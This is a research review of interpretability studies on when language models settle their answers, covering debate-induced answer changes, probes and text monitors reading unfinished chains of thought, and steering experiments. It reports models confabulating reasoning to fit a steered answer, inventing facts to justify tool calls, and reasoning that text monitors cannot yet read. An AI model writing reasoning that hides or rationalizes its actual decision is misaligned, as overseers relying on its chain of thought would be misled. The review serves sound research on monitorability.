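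The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe. For these, the researchers recorded the model's choice between two opposing answers, its rating from 0 to 100, and an action that implied a position. The table shows the results after debate for four models from 2025.

| Model | Changed answers (%) | Average change in rating (points) | Changed actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
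| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 19.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 13.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 23.9 |

After ten rounds of discussion, GPT-5 switched to the opposite answer in 54.7% of cases. This figure counts changed answers, not how much the model's confidence shifted. A move from 51 to 49 on the rating scale counts because it crosses the midpoint, while a move from 95 to 55 does not.

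The rate also depends on the questions. The researchers chose cases on which models from different companies tended to disagree, and many of these were probably close calls. A model may answer a close call differently when asked a second time, even without a debate, so the 54.7% is best compared with how often that happens. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 would abandon an ordinary factual belief.

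Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. In a smaller test with Grok 4, the researchers removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers, compared with 90% for the full texts. It was apparently responding to something broader than the arguments about each issue, such as the text's general outlook. This doesn't fit well with an account in which each relevant statement adds a little evidence.

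We can't tell from GPT-5's answers alone what changed inside the model. It may have come to represent the other position as right, conceded for the sake of the discussion, or taken on a role in which that answer was expected. The probe studies showed that a role can reverse truth scores within a conversation, and a user's opinion can change an answer even without an argument. Geng and colleagues note that stated and internal beliefs may differ, but leave internal beliefs to future work. In their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its answers.

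To test whether the shift lasts, researchers could add new evidence after the debate, as Li and colleagues did after the coin tosses. After the tenth round, some runs would include a short argument for the model's original position, and others an unrelated passage. If the unrelated passage was enough to restore the original answer, the shift probably depended on the debate still being in progress. If the new answer persisted in both cases, it would be robust. Researchers could also run probes at each stage to check whether the internal readings changed along with the answers.

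## Following the final answer through written reasoning

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before they reply, can add thousands of tokens to their own context before giving an answer. Researchers can check which answer the model favors at many points in this text to estimate when its final answer becomes fixed and whether the text has revealed it by then. In some studies, researchers can read the final answer from the activations almost from the start, but in others they can read it only in the last few words. The task and the type of probe each explain part of this difference.

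### Three readings of an unfinished chain of thought

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to predict a model's own final answer, right or wrong, from an unfinished chain of thought. It applies all three to the same chains of thought, written by DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as they answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and mostly tested recall. The others came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

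The attention probe reads the activations at all the tokens so far. In outline, it computes

p = softmax(W Σ aᵢhᵢ + b), with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation at token i in one layer. Training sets q, W and b. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and W and b turn the weighted average into a probability for each of the four options. The researchers trained the probe on beginnings of random length so that it would work at any point in the text.

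Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and the start of an answer, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters.

The third measure uses only the text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the unfinished reasoning and predicts which option the first model will choose. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favor an option.

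Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the first two measures predict the final answer well before the text monitor can, while the model keeps writing as if it were still working on the question. This gap shows only that the text has not yet expressed a preference for an answer, although the word "performative" suggests pretense. On an easy question, a well-informed reader could guess the model's answer from the question alone, but the monitor is instructed not to do this.

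### Why one token was not enough

Linear probes that read the activation at a single token did little better than chance at predicting the final answer. On DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions, the best one was right 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 28% for chance. The best attention probe reached 87.98%.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't maintain the answer at every token, and that the answer it favors changes at particular tokens. This makes sense because a model that can attend to earlier positions doesn't need to copy the answer into the activation for every "the" and "however". The attention probe can find the informative tokens wherever they are.

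An attention probe might also combine information from across the text and compute an answer that the model has not reached. To rule this out, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is a weak control. Random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would score near chance even if the real probe computed some answers itself.

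Two results are better evidence that the probe reads something in the model. Forced answering, which uses no probe, gave similar results in both large models. Without further training, the attention probe also predicted 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA and 50.7% of GPT-OSS's.

### Easy and hard questions

On the MMLU questions, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor matched them only later. The probe did better than chance even while the model was still processing the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also reports answers that are readable before any reasoning. On GPQA, all three measures started at much lower accuracy and rose together.

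To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the measures improve. They smoothed each accuracy curve, took its slope at every 5% of the response, and averaged the differences between the slopes.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
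| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose both curves are straight lines. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the response and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.6, so the measure is 0.5. If the probe rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the monitor from 0.3 to 0.7, both slopes are 0.4 and the measure is zero, although the probe was ahead throughout. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 on GPQA therefore means that each stretch of text raised the probe's and the monitor's accuracy by about the same amount. It doesn't mean that the text revealed the answer as soon as the activations did, and the probe was somewhat ahead.

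For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions was still about half the gap on easy ones, so difficulty has a weaker effect in that model.

The researchers also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On the same MMLU questions, the final answer was harder to read early in these models' reasoning. In the models with 7 to 32 billion weights, probe accuracy stayed flat for much of the reasoning and rose late. In the smallest model, it started near chance. Small models may need to reason through questions that a large model can answer from memory.

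Forced answering was less reliable in the smaller models. In those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, its accuracy fell in the second half of the reasoning, even though the models were getting closer to their final answers. The interruption probably disrupts the models, which don't normally stop in the middle of a calculation.

### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, that's wrong" or "Let me reconsider". If these phrases were only a habit of style, they should be just as common when the model's leaning toward an answer is steady as when it shifts. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU responses in which the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability throughout.

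In these steady responses, 2.0% of steps contained one of the three events, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. In GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. The researchers write in their abstract that such events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe, but the events were only about twice as common in the other responses, which also include some where the probe was moderately confident and never shifted much.

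On one question about Python 3, the probe closely matched the written reasoning. The probe at first favored an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. High probe confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer is final.

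Such matches were not typical. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked whether the text changed course in the next ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1, the text changed course about twice as often after a jump as otherwise on MMLU, but not on GPQA. GPT-OSS also gave opposite results on the two benchmarks, and the results varied with the size of the jump and the number of steps. So backtracking is a sign that the model hasn't settled on an answer, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model's leaning changes. A hard question could cause both the backtracking and the unsteady probe readings without either causing the other.

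### When the answer stops changing

If a probe can read the final answer early, a program can stop the model there and save the remaining tokens. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, presumably for other thresholds.

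An answer that is available early may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of multi-digit arithmetic, distinguishes between whether the model can give the right answer if forced to at some point and whether it would also do so at every later point. Only the second is evidence that the model has committed to the answer. The study also discards forced answers in which the model first resumes its calculation, because these don't show that it already had the answer.

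Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of a model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of the questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, there was no lasting change in the answer. When the task was to choose a software tool, the choice almost never changed.

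These figures depend on how one treats brief flips. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back about three times per response. In one illustration, it goes from C to B, back to C, and later to D, where it stays. Datta and colleagues treat the change to B as noise and the move to D as a real change. This is reasonable for deciding when to stop the model, but a short flip could also mean that the model briefly favored a rival answer, and one can't distinguish this from noise using forced answers alone.

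On forecasting questions, reasoning seems to affect mainly how firmly the model chooses an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that the forced answer matched the model's most frequent answer after free reasoning on 67% of test questions. Reasoning made the leading candidate more probable on about as many questions. It raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training.

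### A sudden jump

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for a single sentence that settles the answer. They forced an answer after each sentence i and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the model's top choice. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If the probabilities after each of four sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence, where the largest increase occurs. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually rose in one jump.

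The position of the boundary varied widely between models. On four sets of math, logic and science problems, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty. This is compatible with what Boppana and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every question the model answered correctly without reasoning. That removes most of the easy recall questions on which DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable from the start.

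Before the boundary, the model sometimes favored a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped it. In gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, responses with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly produced the same guesses. This is fairly good evidence that one answer can replace another within a chain of thought, and that the guesses depend more on the problem than on chance.

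To test whether the text before the boundary matters, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about contest math problems by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut the text off there, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the full text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% stayed the same. The model therefore relied on the earlier text. With only the later numbers changed, it could still read the intact calculation and perhaps the result, so the test doesn't show that the model held the answer in any form beyond what it had written. In a math problem, the boundary may simply be the sentence where the calculation reaches its result.

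After the boundary, the model often rechecks or questions its answer, but this text has little effect on what it says when forced to answer. Scalena and colleagues caution that the text could still have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for follow-up questions.

### Reading the next candidate instead

A probe trained to find the final answer can also succeed by detecting only the next word. Just before a model writes "B", its activation must contain the information needed to produce "B". If B is also the final answer, the probe will do well at that point, even if it detects no decision about the answer.

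Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated a model's final answer from the candidate it is about to name by looking at places where they differ. Suppose a puzzle has the candidates red, blue and green, and the answer is green. While working through the rules, the model is about to write "blue" in order to reject it. The researchers took the activation at the token just before "blue" and trained two probes of the same type, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. They used only correct responses, and only places where the model had not yet named the right answer.

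The two probes need different baselines. With five candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds one time in five. The next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed one time in four. Averaged over the puzzles, the baselines were .186 for the final answer and .234 for the next candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate scored .966 and the probe for the final answer .221. The researchers subtract the baselines and compare what is left:

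(.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) ≈ .70

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next candidate also dominated at every layer tested from layer 20 up, so the pattern was not just an effect of the last layer, where the activation is used to predict the next token.

The final answer became readable only right before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe scored .182 sixteen tokens before that point, .857 one token before, and .389 two tokens after. A reader who averaged the scores over the whole conclusion might mistake this peak for growing conviction.

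A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak. Han and colleagues checked this by adding a vector for the correct candidate to each activation and retraining the probe. The score rose to .975 with the vector at full strength, .317 at a tenth of that strength, and .249 at a thirtieth. The observed score of .221 was below all three, so the probe would have detected even a fairly faint signal of this form. It could still have missed an answer encoded in another way.

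The final answer may also have scored low midway through the written reasoning because Llama had not yet computed it. Without written reasoning, Llama answered these puzzles at chance level, so it probably had to work through the rules first.

In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then named that other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. This suggests that the candidate a model names next and its final choice can vary separately. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect, and a separate steering test failed its own check.

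### When the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues then found the opposite in Qwen3-8B when it reasoned about MMLU questions in its thinking mode. They used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues and tested every position where the next option letter to appear within 64 tokens differed from the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by .628, while the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by .230.

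The sizes are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing, which makes it a harder target. But several checks suggest that the final answer really was readable:

- It was already readable before the model had mentioned any option letter, with a score .402 above the baseline.
- On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was not solving the questions itself.
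- Repeating the last letter mentioned did much worse than the probe, so the probe wasn't just copying recent text.

The second check also answers the worry about the attention probe better than the random labels did.

The researchers can't say what reversed the order, because the two experiments differ in the task, the model, the type of probe, the positions and whether the thinking mode was on. They tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running both models on both tasks under one procedure. On the puzzles, the attention probes for the next candidate did not train properly. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their error even on the training data. This failure is more likely due to the probe than to the model, because a simpler probe had read the next candidate almost perfectly in the earlier puzzle experiment.

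The comparison did produce a result for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, where the final answer was again easier to read than the next letter, by .356 at the more reliable of two layers. Han and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they changed their rules after a training check failed. If it holds up, the same model gives opposite results on the two tasks. The task, the probe or the thinking mode could each still be responsible for the reversal.

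### A decision that appears at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent, for instance when the group had accepted a false claim. They trained linear probes to predict the decision from the activation at a single position. Their baseline, a simple classifier trained on the words of the conversation, reached an AUROC of 0.631.

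Before the reasoning began, the probe's AUROC was 0.664. At one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the way through, it was between 0.64 and 0.68, not reliably above the baseline. At the end, it was 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late instead of building up gradually.

The last reading may instead reflect the reasons that the model has usually written down by then. The baseline covers only the words of the conversation, so it doesn't test this. The model is also about to output its decision, which is where Han and colleagues would expect a high score. The same applies to a version of the model that the researchers trained to decide without reasoning, where the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, immediately before the decision.

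The low readings are also ambiguous, because the same kind of probe missed the answer in DeepSeek-R1. The sample was small, with 196 cases and four positions. In a test with complete conversations, the probe found a modest signal before the reasoning.

Other results also suggest that the decision comes late. A second probe predicted which kind of contribution the conversation lacked, such as a correction or a definition. Its accuracy was about 50% before the reasoning began and fell to 33.5% by the end, compared with 20% for guessing among the five kinds. The model thus seemed to represent what was missing before it settled on what to do about it.

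Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler changed even more, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the format. But compared with the filler, the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back toward the ones the model made with its full reasoning. The first half therefore influenced the decision, although the probe could not read a decision there.

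### Arithmetic in small models

The forum post *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* reports how five Qwen1.5 models answered three-option multiple-choice questions in arithmetic, such as adding 10 to 50, multiplying the result by 100 and dividing by 50. The models have up to 14 billion weights and no special training for reasoning. Without written reasoning, no model got more than half of the questions right. When they wrote out their reasoning, all except the smallest got over 75% right.

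When forced to answer 60% to 80% of the way through its reasoning, the model did hardly better than at the start, and it succeeded only at the end. Single-token linear probes stayed near chance until the model wrote out the result (120 in this example). In this case, both methods indicate that the answer was not available early.

The final answer was nevertheless predictable. The author restarted the reasoning from the end of each sentence and sampled ten new continuations each time. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, nearly all the continuations reached the same answer, even those that started early in the reasoning. This consistency is not evidence that the model represented the answer before it began reasoning, since a person who repeats a long multiplication will usually get the same product each time without knowing it in advance.

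One apparent change in belief in these experiments was an artifact of the probes' training data. The small models tended to favor certain letters when forced to answer, and which letter they favored depended on how many sentences they had written. Probes trained to predict the forced answers learned this pattern, so they showed two groups of responses merging abruptly partway through. The merging largely disappeared when the author balanced the training data.

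In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that models doing multi-step arithmetic compute the answer during the reasoning rather than before it.

### What goes with early and late answers

| Study | Task | Model | Measure | When the final answer becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Recall | DeepSeek-R1 | Attention probe, forced answering | Often from the start |
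| Boppana and colleagues | Hard science | DeepSeek-R1 | Attention probe, forced answering | Gradually |
| Han and colleagues | MMLU | Qwen3-8B | Attention probe | Before the first option letter |
| Han and colleagues | Puzzles | Qwen3.5-4B | Single-token probe | Just before the model writes it |
| Mendi and Bent | Speaking or staying silent | Qwen3-8B | Single-token probe | In the last quarter |
| *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* | Arithmetic | Qwen1.5 | Single-token probe, forced answering | When the model computes it |

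The best-supported explanation for when the answer appears is the task. It appears early on questions that a model can often answer from memory, and late on tasks that models did badly without written reasoning. Without it, the Qwen1.5 models failed most of the arithmetic questions, Llama guessed on the puzzles, and Qwen3-8B spoke at nearly every opportunity. In these cases, the model needs intermediate results that it can only pass to its lower layers by writing them out.

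The table doesn't fully separate the effect of the probe type from the effect of the task. Every late reading in it involves a single-token probe, and such a probe also missed DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions when both other measures found them early. A late reading from a single-token probe is therefore weak evidence unless another method agrees. Forced answering supports the late reading for arithmetic. Tests with shortened reasoning give some support for the late reading of the decision to speak, but nobody has yet applied an attention probe to those responses.

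Models do differ, but the differences are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's answers were readable earlier than those of its smaller relatives, but those models also had different training. Han and colleagues could barely read the final answer of one of these relatives, with 7 billion weights, a quarter of the way through its reasoning, but their probe used only the latest 64 tokens and could have missed an answer stored further back. Qwen3-8B appears in both the early and the late rows, so when an answer becomes readable must depend on more than the model.

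## Answers set before the reasoning and errors admitted after it

If a probe predicts a model's final answer before the reasoning begins, it may be detecting a decision the model has already made, or only a feature of the question that correlates with that answer. Researchers have combined such probes with interventions, most often steering, to distinguish the two. The same combination has helped explain why a model sometimes withdraws a wrong answer right after giving it, and why it more often does not.

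### The last token before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible, another whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. They sorted the training questions by the answer the model eventually gave and computed

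w = μ_yes − μ_no

where μ_yes and μ_no are the average activations for the two groups. This difference-of-means probe scores a new activation by its cosine with w. The order of the options varied at random, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
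|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable behavior | 0.996 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Sports | 0.910 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Logic | 0.748 | 68.6 | 78.2 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the logic answers during the reasoning, which would fit other researchers' finding that answers appear late in arithmetic and puzzles. The table supports their conclusion only in part. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to read before the reasoning. On the logic questions, early answers were easiest to read in Gemma 2 9B (0.878), although reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 points, and hardest to read in Gemma 2 2B (0.688), although reasoning didn't help it at all.

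Even when a probe can predict an answer early, the answer can still change. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers. But it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers on the sports task, even though the probe had predicted them with an AUROC of 0.956. Misleading reasoning had a stronger effect. On the anachronisms task, where the probe was almost perfect, reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of the answers.

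### Steering toward the opposite answer

To test whether w influences the answer, the researchers added αw to the activation at every generated token, with α between −20 and 20. In every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. The random vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if they reduced the model to guessing. According to a summary by Jo (2026) in *Committed Before Reasoning*, steering along w flipped more than half.

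The written reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence about him seem plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

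A language model sorted the flipped responses into types. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 confabulations and 40 responses with true premises but the wrong conclusion. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Such breakdowns in reasoning were the most common result, and they became more frequent as the steering got stronger. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning toward a fixed answer, but confabulations made up only about a quarter of the sample.

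They also argue that w acts on the answer directly, rather than through the text, because the model wrote true arguments with wrong conclusions. This is probably right, but the direct effect may not involve an early decision. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model toward "yes" or "no" then. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer.

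Through the logit lens, the words closest to the direction were general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, so the direction doesn't seem to mean "my answer will be no" either. Before it began to reason, the model may have detected that something in the sentence was out of place, and the answer usually follows from that.

In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped only slightly more answers than random vectors did. Steering failed even on anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

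### Whether to call a tool

Steering does work on some reasoning models when the decision is about an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Some requests lacked information the tool needed, and others didn't match any available tool. In both models, a linear probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

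Mendi and Bent, by contrast, could barely predict from the same point whether Qwen3-8B would join a conversation. The tool decision may be easier to guess from the prompt, for example when the list of tools is empty. A classifier trained only on the words of the prompt, like the one Mendi and Bent used as a baseline, would show how much of the 0.9 comes from such cues.

The probe became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its first reading agreed with its last in over 80% of cases, so some decisions apparently changed during the reasoning. This fits the temporary guesses that Scalena and colleagues found before a model commits to an answer. Jo ran a very small test that asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In five of six responses that ended with the right answer, "drive", the model seemed to lean toward "walk" shortly before committing.

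Esakkiraja and colleagues again steered with the difference between two averages, this time for responses with and without a tool call. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model | Benchmark | Suppressing a call | Inducing a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
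| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector for the unrelated distinction between true and false statements flipped no decisions.

When steering induced a tool call, the model usually made up a justification in its reasoning. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the tool was for volume but decided that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the responses and agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other 5, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

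Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalization of a decision already made. But some of the invention was unavoidable, because a model that calls a tool without the required information has to fill in something. Suppressing a call instead produced mainly longer and more hesitant reasoning in 18 of the 27 flips that both judges classified the same way for Qwen3-4B on When2Call.

Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the strongest setting flipped only 18% to 29% of its decisions. The steered text probably helps to change the decision, since each steered sentence becomes input for the next. If the reasoning merely described a decision fixed in advance, switching it off should make little difference to the flip rate. Steering a longer response also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

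### Forecasts before and after reasoning

A forecast is less likely than an arithmetic answer to depend on written intermediate steps, and much of it seems to be set before the reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 32-billion-parameter model's immediate forecasts usually matched its forecasts after reasoning, including on two further sets of news questions (64% and 56% matched). Its stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

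This may be partly because the prompts usually included news articles. A related 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer, and about 30% when they didn't. Many forecasts may therefore require little more than picking a likely answer from the text, which a model can do in one forward pass.

The researchers then changed the evidence instead of the activations, by removing one article from the prompt or adding a misleading one. In the smaller model, they measured how far the stated probability moved, how much the wording of the reasoning changed, and how far a probe's output moved. They had trained the probe to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct, so it measures something like confidence and doesn't identify the answer.

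Across 1,792 cases, the shift in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the shift in the probe and 0.215 with the shift in the wording. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance between two runs, yet the probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107.

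The contrast between 0.565 and 0.215 exaggerates the probe's advantage. The lower figure covers only the 1,303 cases in which the researchers removed an article, while the higher one also includes 489 with a misleading article. The probe also estimates the chance of being right, which is close to what the model states as its probability, while the text measure only compares words and characters. Changing a single word, such as "likely" to "unlikely", would barely affect the text measure. A fairer comparison would use a second language model to read the reasoning and estimate how confident the forecaster is.

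Some of the 107 silent changes may be noise, because the researchers averaged only three forecasts per prompt. The model also often disclosed the evidence that misled it. On 81% of questions with a fake article, it adopted the article's claim and cited it.

The researchers changed only the prompt, so the correlation can't show that the state the probe reads produces the forecast. The new evidence could affect the state and the forecast separately.

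### Withdrawing an answer

The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* measured confidence before an outcome was known. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) used a similar probe on answers that a model had just given and should have known were wrong.

The researchers asked models to name, for instance, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but correctly answer "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. The researchers kept wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, along with correct answers that it confirmed. They then put each answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue from there. They counted any immediate admission that the answer was wrong as a retraction, whether or not the model gave a better one.

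The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them on questions of this type, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. When the models had to name a celebrity's child, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers from three other question sets, which contained no retractions, to measure what they call the model's momentary belief. When applied to the models' own answers, the probes distinguished right from wrong poorly but predicted retraction considerably better. A model could represent "Hillary Clinton" as a correct answer just after naming her, even if it would have rejected her when asked about her birthplace, and it then usually did not retract the answer.

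The two apparently conflicting representations may never be active together. The model retrieves the birthplace in another forward pass, when asked about it separately, but may not retrieve it at all while naming politicians. The probe reading and the separate answer therefore show a conflict between the model's momentary assessment and what its weights can produce, which is weaker than a conflict within one activation.

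To steer the models, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in the other question sets. They added or subtracted this difference at several layers, but only at the last token of the answer. Steering toward "incorrect" made the models retract over 70% of all answers, and steering toward "correct" reduced retractions to almost zero.

Some of this effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Llama stopped right after 74% of its answers to questions like the one about politicians. Steering toward "incorrect" cut this to 0.2%, and steering toward "correct" raised it to 99%. Yang and Jia therefore also added the word "is" after the answer to make the model continue. The table gives Llama's results on the same questions, in percent.

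| Condition | Wrong answers withdrawn | Withdrawn answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26 | 90 |
| "is" added | 57 | 83 |
| "is" added, steered toward "incorrect" | 97 | 50 |
| "is" added, steered toward "correct" | 32 | 98 |

Without steering, adding one word more than doubled the share of errors the model admitted, though it made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children. So a missing retraction doesn't always mean the model treats its answer as correct, because it may have stopped too soon to check. Steering did more than make the model continue, but it didn't make the model better at spotting errors, since half of the answers it withdrew after steering toward "incorrect" were correct.

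To trace how the edit spreads, Yang and Jia copied only the answer token's value vectors, which pass information on to later tokens, from a steered run into an unsteered one, again with "is" added. This made Llama withdraw 98% of its wrong answers about people such as politicians, roughly as many as full steering did. Copying how strongly the answer token attended to the words of the answer had little effect. So the later text seems to depend on what the answer's own representation passes on.

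### An error signal that nobody asked for

Retractions are unprompted, but models also notice errors when a user asks them to check. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the correct answers but also 68% of the wrong ones.

A probe at the line break just after the answer predicted which errors the model would catch, with an AUROC of at least 0.89 among the wrong answers. The line break comes before the request to check, so the model had already assessed the answer when it reached the request. The probability the model assigned to the answer while writing it did not predict which errors it would catch (AUROC 0.481). This suggests that judging a finished answer differs from producing it. Kamath and colleagues similarly found that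 checking a fact differs from recalling it.

The causal tests used activations from the model's own normal runs instead of an added vector. The researchers measured error detection with d′, a score that is 0 when the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the answer's embeddings with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the normal activation at the line break, in one layer, and d′ rose to 0.89:

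(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 0.74

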